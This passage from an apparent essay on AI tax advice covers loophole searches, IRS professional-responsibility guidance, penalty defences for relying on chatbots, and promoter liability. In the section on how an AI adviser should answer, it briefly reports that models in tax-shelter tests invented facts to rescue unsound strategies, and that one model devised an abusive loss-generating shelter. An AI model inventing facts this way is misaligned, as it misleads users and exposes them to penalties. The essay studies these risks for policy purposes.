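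Widespread use also lowers each user's chance of being audited. If the IRS can examine 10,000 returns on an issue and 5,000 taxpayers make the claim, the IRS can examine them all. If two million make the claim, each has a one in 200 chance of being examined. But two million identical claims are hard to hide. IRS staff could ask the chatbot the same question, and the agency could warn everyone with a single public notice. A private system that serves a few very rich clients would be harder to detect.

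The free-riding objection does not apply to a settled entitlement. When Congress creates a tax credit, it accepts that everyone who qualifies may claim it. If the Supreme Court had upheld a deduction, as it did in *Gitlitz*, an adviser who kept quiet about it to protect public revenue would be replacing the law with her own view of good policy. Wendel also rejects that practice.

Free-riding matters more when the law is unsettled, because considering what would happen if everyone used a shelter can help an adviser interpret the statute. If anyone with a capital gain could create a matching paper loss for a small fee, the tax on capital gains would become voluntary. Congress is unlikely to have intended that, so an adviser has good reason to doubt any reading that allows it. This is only evidence of what the law means, because legislatures sometimes enact rules that defeat themselves.

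The provider of a widely used system should therefore review its common tax answers as if it were publishing a rule for everyone. It could also tell the tax authority about gaps it finds in the public text of the tax code, without naming any user. It would need to be more careful about reporting a plan that a user devised and described in confidence.

### What human advisers had to lose

Whatever their view of the law, human advisers could explore few loopholes because their time was expensive, and they had reputations to protect. Wendel describes an economic theory in which lawyers and auditors act as gatekeepers who vouch for clients. In this theory, they stay honest because they have less to gain from any one client's dishonesty than the client does and would lose years of accumulated trust if someone exposed it. He finds the theory incomplete because it makes fear of sanctions the only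 reason for honesty. The shelter years support his doubt, since KPMG and Jenkens & Gilchrist both sold shelters despite their valuable reputations.

The IRS can bar a human practitioner from practice, but an AI model has no licence to lose. One bad tax answer to one user will hardly affect the reputation of the model's provider.

Before chatbots, a client who wanted a favourable opinion had to find a willing expert, and risked getting written warnings from the others. With a chatbot, he can ask again. For NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three staff members asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven questions. The chatbots got a lot right, especially when the answer was clear-cut, but their answers varied when the testers repeated a question. Suppose that in one answer out of ten, a chatbot rates a weak claim "more likely than not" to succeed. A user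 who asks 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one such answer, which he can save while deleting the rest.

At KPMG, Watson and Rosenthal objected in writing, and investigators later learned from their emails what the firm had known. If a program ran the whole process, there might be no such record. A provider could assign a second model to argue against every strategy, although it might make the same errors as the first.

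None of these restraints stopped the shelter industry, but AI providers could build some better ones. They could keep a record of repeated questions and tell the user when the answers conflict. They could also test a model on hundreds of known bad shelters before releasing it, a test Brown & Wood could hardly have given its lawyer Raymond Ruble.

Hatfield (2019), in *Professionally Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that panels of private experts run experiments on AI tax-planning products and certify those that were legally sound and improved the professional's own understanding. The IRS would give professionals who used a certified product a presumptive defence against penalties for their mistakes. Hatfield expected this to lead professionals to prefer certified products, which would give developers a reason to seek certification.

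The proposal would replace part of what licensing does for human advisers. But if certification provided a defence, professionals could use a program's approval much like a shelter opinion letter, buying it for protection without having to believe it. The panels would also have to test products on strategies found through mass searches, because a product that gives reliable answers about ordinary deductions could pass a general test and still approve hundreds of bad shelters.

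### How an AI adviser should answer

The entitlement standard leads to fairly specific rules for a system that gives tax advice.

- It should give what it considers the best reading of the law, even when the user asks only for an argument in his favour. It can add a weaker argument if it labels it as weaker.
- It should state how likely the position is to succeed and what could defeat it, and allow for how the strategy was found.
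- It should assess the position as if the IRS will examine it. A user can look up audit rates, but the system should not offer them as a reason to make a claim.
- It should ask for missing facts and refuse to assume convenient ones.
- It should recommend disclosure for a serious position that may well be wrong, and explain that disclosure does not make the position correct.

The rule about facts needs particular attention because a system trying to be helpful may itself supply the fact on which the tax benefit depends. NerdWallet found that chatbots made assumptions about who users were and what they wanted, and the models in the Shelter Check tests invented facts to rescue strategies that did not work.

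Suppose a consultant took $200,000 from his company as pay last year. He asks an AI system to write a loan agreement, dated last January, so that he can leave the money off his return. The system should refuse, because no loan existed and the agreement would be false. It can explain what a real loan would require, including a duty to repay. If he says, "Assume it was a loan," the system can discuss that hypothetical, but it still should not write the agreement.

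Another user has a gain of $2 million and asks for a matching loss that would cost her almost nothing. The system might suggest something like the common trust fund strategy that o1-preview devised. Even if every document were accurate and every step took place, the strategy would probably fail under the economic substance doctrine. The system should tell her so, name the penalty, and decline to draft the steps. Disclosure would reduce the penalty but would not give her the loss. Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Tax Court Sustains 40 Percent Accuracy-Related Penalties in Microcaptive Insurance Case* (2026) describes a May ruling that upheld the 40 percent penalties against taxpayers who had not disclosed an arrangement without economic substance. The system can still help her look for real losses elsewhere in her portfolio.

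The third user owns an insolvent company and is in the same position as the *Gitlitz* shareholders were before the Supreme Court ruled. The facts are true, and nobody arranged them for tax reasons. The system may raise the deduction even if he has not asked about it. It should explain the literal reading and the objection that Congress probably never planned this benefit, tell him which it thinks a court would accept, and recommend that he disclose the claim. If he decides to make the claim, it can help him do so openly.

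An AI tax adviser may need to treat the same information differently depending on its use. A law student who asks how BLIPS worked should get a full explanation, even though a would-be promoter could pretend to be a student, because explaining a shelter the IRS already knows about does little harm. Tailoring a new shelter to a user's income and drafting its documents is much closer to what KPMG did.

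### The IRS's guidance for professionals

The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which disciplines tax practitioners, issued an alert on AI on 24 June 2026. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* explains that the office applied the existing rules of Circular 230 without adding a separate code for AI. Practitioners must check the facts, citations and calculations an AI system produces, and understand how the system works and where it tends to fail. Heads of firms must train staff and vet outside tools. The office also warned against billing clients for hours that AI saved.

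The office told practitioners to treat an AI draft of written advice as a starting point, and said that relying on a system may be unreasonable if nobody can see how it reached its answer. This closely matches the rule against assuming convenient facts. The existing ban on considering the odds of an audit also applies, so a practitioner cannot adopt an AI-drafted opinion that depends on them. According to *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Valdez, 2026), the agency's own employees should not use generative AI to make binding determinations.

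Much of the alert deals with errors such as invented citations, which courts have already punished. The Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* reports that in *Clinco*, a 2026 Tax Court case, Judge Mark Holmes wrote that fake authorities can make a case collapse. Checking citations would not have exposed the flaw in FLIP, which relied on real regulations. An AI-generated shelter could likewise cite only real law and still claim a benefit that the law does not give.

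The alert addresses professionals, so it offers little protection to someone who asks a chatbot directly and files his own return. Alarie, McCreight and Tucciarone (2023) argued that responsibility for bad AI tax advice will ultimately rest with the human professionals best placed to check it. That leaves open who is responsible when there is no professional. Alarie also runs a company that sells AI tax software. In March, Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026) criticized software companies for promoting AI tools while passing liability for errors to their customers, and called for federal standards.

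### Whether an AI answer protects against penalties

An AI answer can replace an opinion letter only if a taxpayer can use it to avoid penalties. Under the usual test for relying on advice, which Weaver's *Is Relying on Tax Preparation Software a Defense Against IRS Penalties?* sets out, the taxpayer must have relied on a competent professional, given that professional complete and accurate information, and acted in good faith. A chatbot is not a professional in the ordinary sense, so a taxpayer who consulted nobody else will have trouble meeting the first requirement.

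The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS, advises people in *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026) not to rely solely on AI for tax advice and reminds them that they remain responsible for their returns. In *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, the tax lawyer Wood (2026) attributes to the office the stronger view that relying on AI advice without checking it with a professional is unlikely to count as reasonable. That may be a good prediction, but the office's page does not discuss penalties.

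Cases about older tax software point to a less absolute rule. Jiaxing Huang received gifts from her parents abroad, and TurboTax's guidance was that recipients do not report gifts of money. This was wrong for large foreign gifts, and the IRS initially charged her about $91,000 in penalties. In 2025 a federal court in California refused to dismiss her claim that she had reasonable cause, but it did not decide whether she was right. According to Parker Tax Publishing's *Reasonable Cause Defense Based on Bad TurboTax Advice Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge considered her inexperience and the complexity of the law. The same court had rejected a TurboTax defence at a later stage of another case.

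Huang, unlike a shelter buyer, was trying to find out what the law required, and the software gave her a plain answer. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 times for a way to erase a $2 million gain can hardly claim the same purpose. Courts applying the defence already consider a taxpayer's experience and efforts to get the tax right, so they could protect Huang without protecting the shelter buyer. If the buyer's transaction lacks economic substance, the 2010 penalty allows no such defence anyway.

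Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) raised the harder case of a client who relies on an accountant who used AI. If the accountant reviewed the answer and adopted it as her own, the client has relied on her judgment in the usual way. If she forwarded it unread, she exercised no judgment, but the client may have no way of knowing. Penalising the accountant would then be fairer than penalising a client who gave her accurate facts and believed her.

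Courts should be cautious about extending the defence further. Shelter opinions at least cost enough to limit how many people bought them. If a saved chatbot answer could remove a penalty, anyone could obtain the protection for almost nothing, and the penalty would deter very few bad claims.

### Whether an AI provider could be a promoter

After the KPMG scandal, Congress replaced the old registration rules with duties for "material advisors". Broadly, these are people or firms that give material help or advice on a reportable transaction and earn more than a set amount from it. They must disclose the transaction to the IRS, and according to the IRS's manual, each must also keep a list of the people it advised.

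A company could meet this definition if it sold a search system to wealthy clients, helped them carry out the results and charged large fees. It is much less clear that the provider of a general chatbot would, since it may not know that a user acted on an answer and may earn only a small subscription fee. Keeping a list of everyone who discussed a reportable transaction would also mean monitoring private conversations, including those of students and journalists. A duty that applied once a system began to prepare documents or a return would cover the more serious cases with less intrusion.

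A separate penalty, under section 6700 of the tax code, applies to people who organise or sell a plan and make false statements about its tax benefits. *The Unavoidable Overlap of Promoter Investigations and Taxpayer Audits* explains that the penalty can extend beyond classic promoters to people who help to organise a plan or sell it indirectly. The government must also show that the person knew or had reason to know that the statement was false. Liskow's *Federal Court Upholds IRS Promoter Penalties Against Art Donation Program Operator* describes a case in which the court required clear and convincing evidence of this.

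An AI provider's argument that it knew nothing about a particular answer would be harder to accept if its own tests had shown that most of the strategies its system approved were unsound, and it still advertised them as reliable. A provider that had tested its system carefully and warned users about the results would have a much better defence. Some providers might avoid testing to avoid learning about such problems, but regulators could prevent this by requiring tests for products sold for tax planning.

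In 2022, Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggested a simpler rule, under which the IRS or Congress would require taxpayers to report any strategy that they or their advisers found with an AI tool unavailable to the general public. They exempted public tools to spare ordinary research on commercial databases. Some reporting rules already depend on how a deal came about, such as whether the adviser demanded confidentiality or promised to refund fees if the plan failed.

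The proposal fits the entitlement standard because it leaves sound claims alone and only removes their secrecy. But public models have improved greatly since 2022, so the exception might now cover many of the tools that concern the IRS. A firm could also find a strategy with a private system and then present it as a lawyer's own discovery. A rule based on systematic searching, whoever owns the tool, would be better targeted but just as hard to enforce.

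### Giving governments the first search

The same researchers want governments to find loopholes before taxpayers do. They compare this to computer security, where friendly hackers look for weaknesses so others can fix them. The search requires only public legal texts, so academics could do it without seeing confidential tax returns. If they found a plausible strategy, the IRS could require taxpayers to report using it, or the government could amend the law or revoke the ruling that made it possible.

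Courts could use this help when checking whether a ruling permits a tax shelter. In *Peracchi*, a case about basis, the judges spent two paragraphs checking that they had not approved an exotic shelter, and considered only a few possibilities. An error that favours the government can also cause problems, because promoters may combine it with another rule, as PwC did with the IRS's zero-basis ruling.

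Private firms may already be ahead of academics and the IRS, since large accounting firms can more easily afford the considerable computing power needed to search all existing law. In Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on*, Blair-Stanek worried that such firms might be secretly building these systems. This was only a suspicion, but the firms have an obvious reason to build them and little reason to announce it.

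This concern helps explain why Blair-Stanek and colleagues withheld 31 of the 36 strategies in their dataset. They wanted to protect their test and to keep the strategies away from anyone using AI to devise shelters for taxpayers. Outsiders therefore cannot freely check the test results, but taxpayers lose very little, because the strategies came from public sources and many no longer work. A researcher also owes strangers no duty to explain how to use the strategies, whereas a client's own adviser should tell him about a benefit that the law gives him.

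The benefits of searching for loopholes first are easy to exaggerate. Blair-Stanek and colleagues say that tax-minimization schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year, but the IRS document they cite projects the whole tax gap. That gap includes tax lost when people hide income or do not pay what they admit they owe, and finding loopholes would not reduce those losses.

Officials also have their own interests, and the tax authority might treat every surprising saving as abuse, including benefits that courts would uphold. Blair-Stanek and colleagues want their system to catch lawful planning as well as avoidance, since both reduce revenue. That is reasonable for a draft bill, because nobody is yet entitled to anything under it. Under existing law, a taxpayer is entitled to a benefit until Congress removes it, and the IRS should not use a warning notice to scare him out of claiming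 it. A fair search would also look for provisions that tax people more than Congress intended.

Searching for loopholes before a bill passes could strengthen some of them. Suppose Congress receives a program's warning that a bill would let retirement accounts own a new kind of tax-free company, and passes the bill unchanged. A taxpayer could later argue that Congress knew about the benefit and accepted it, which would help him under the Tenth Circuit's test in *Liberty Global*. The argument would be weak if the warning was one of thousands that nobody had read, but much stronger if a committee had discussed the warning and decided not to change the bill.
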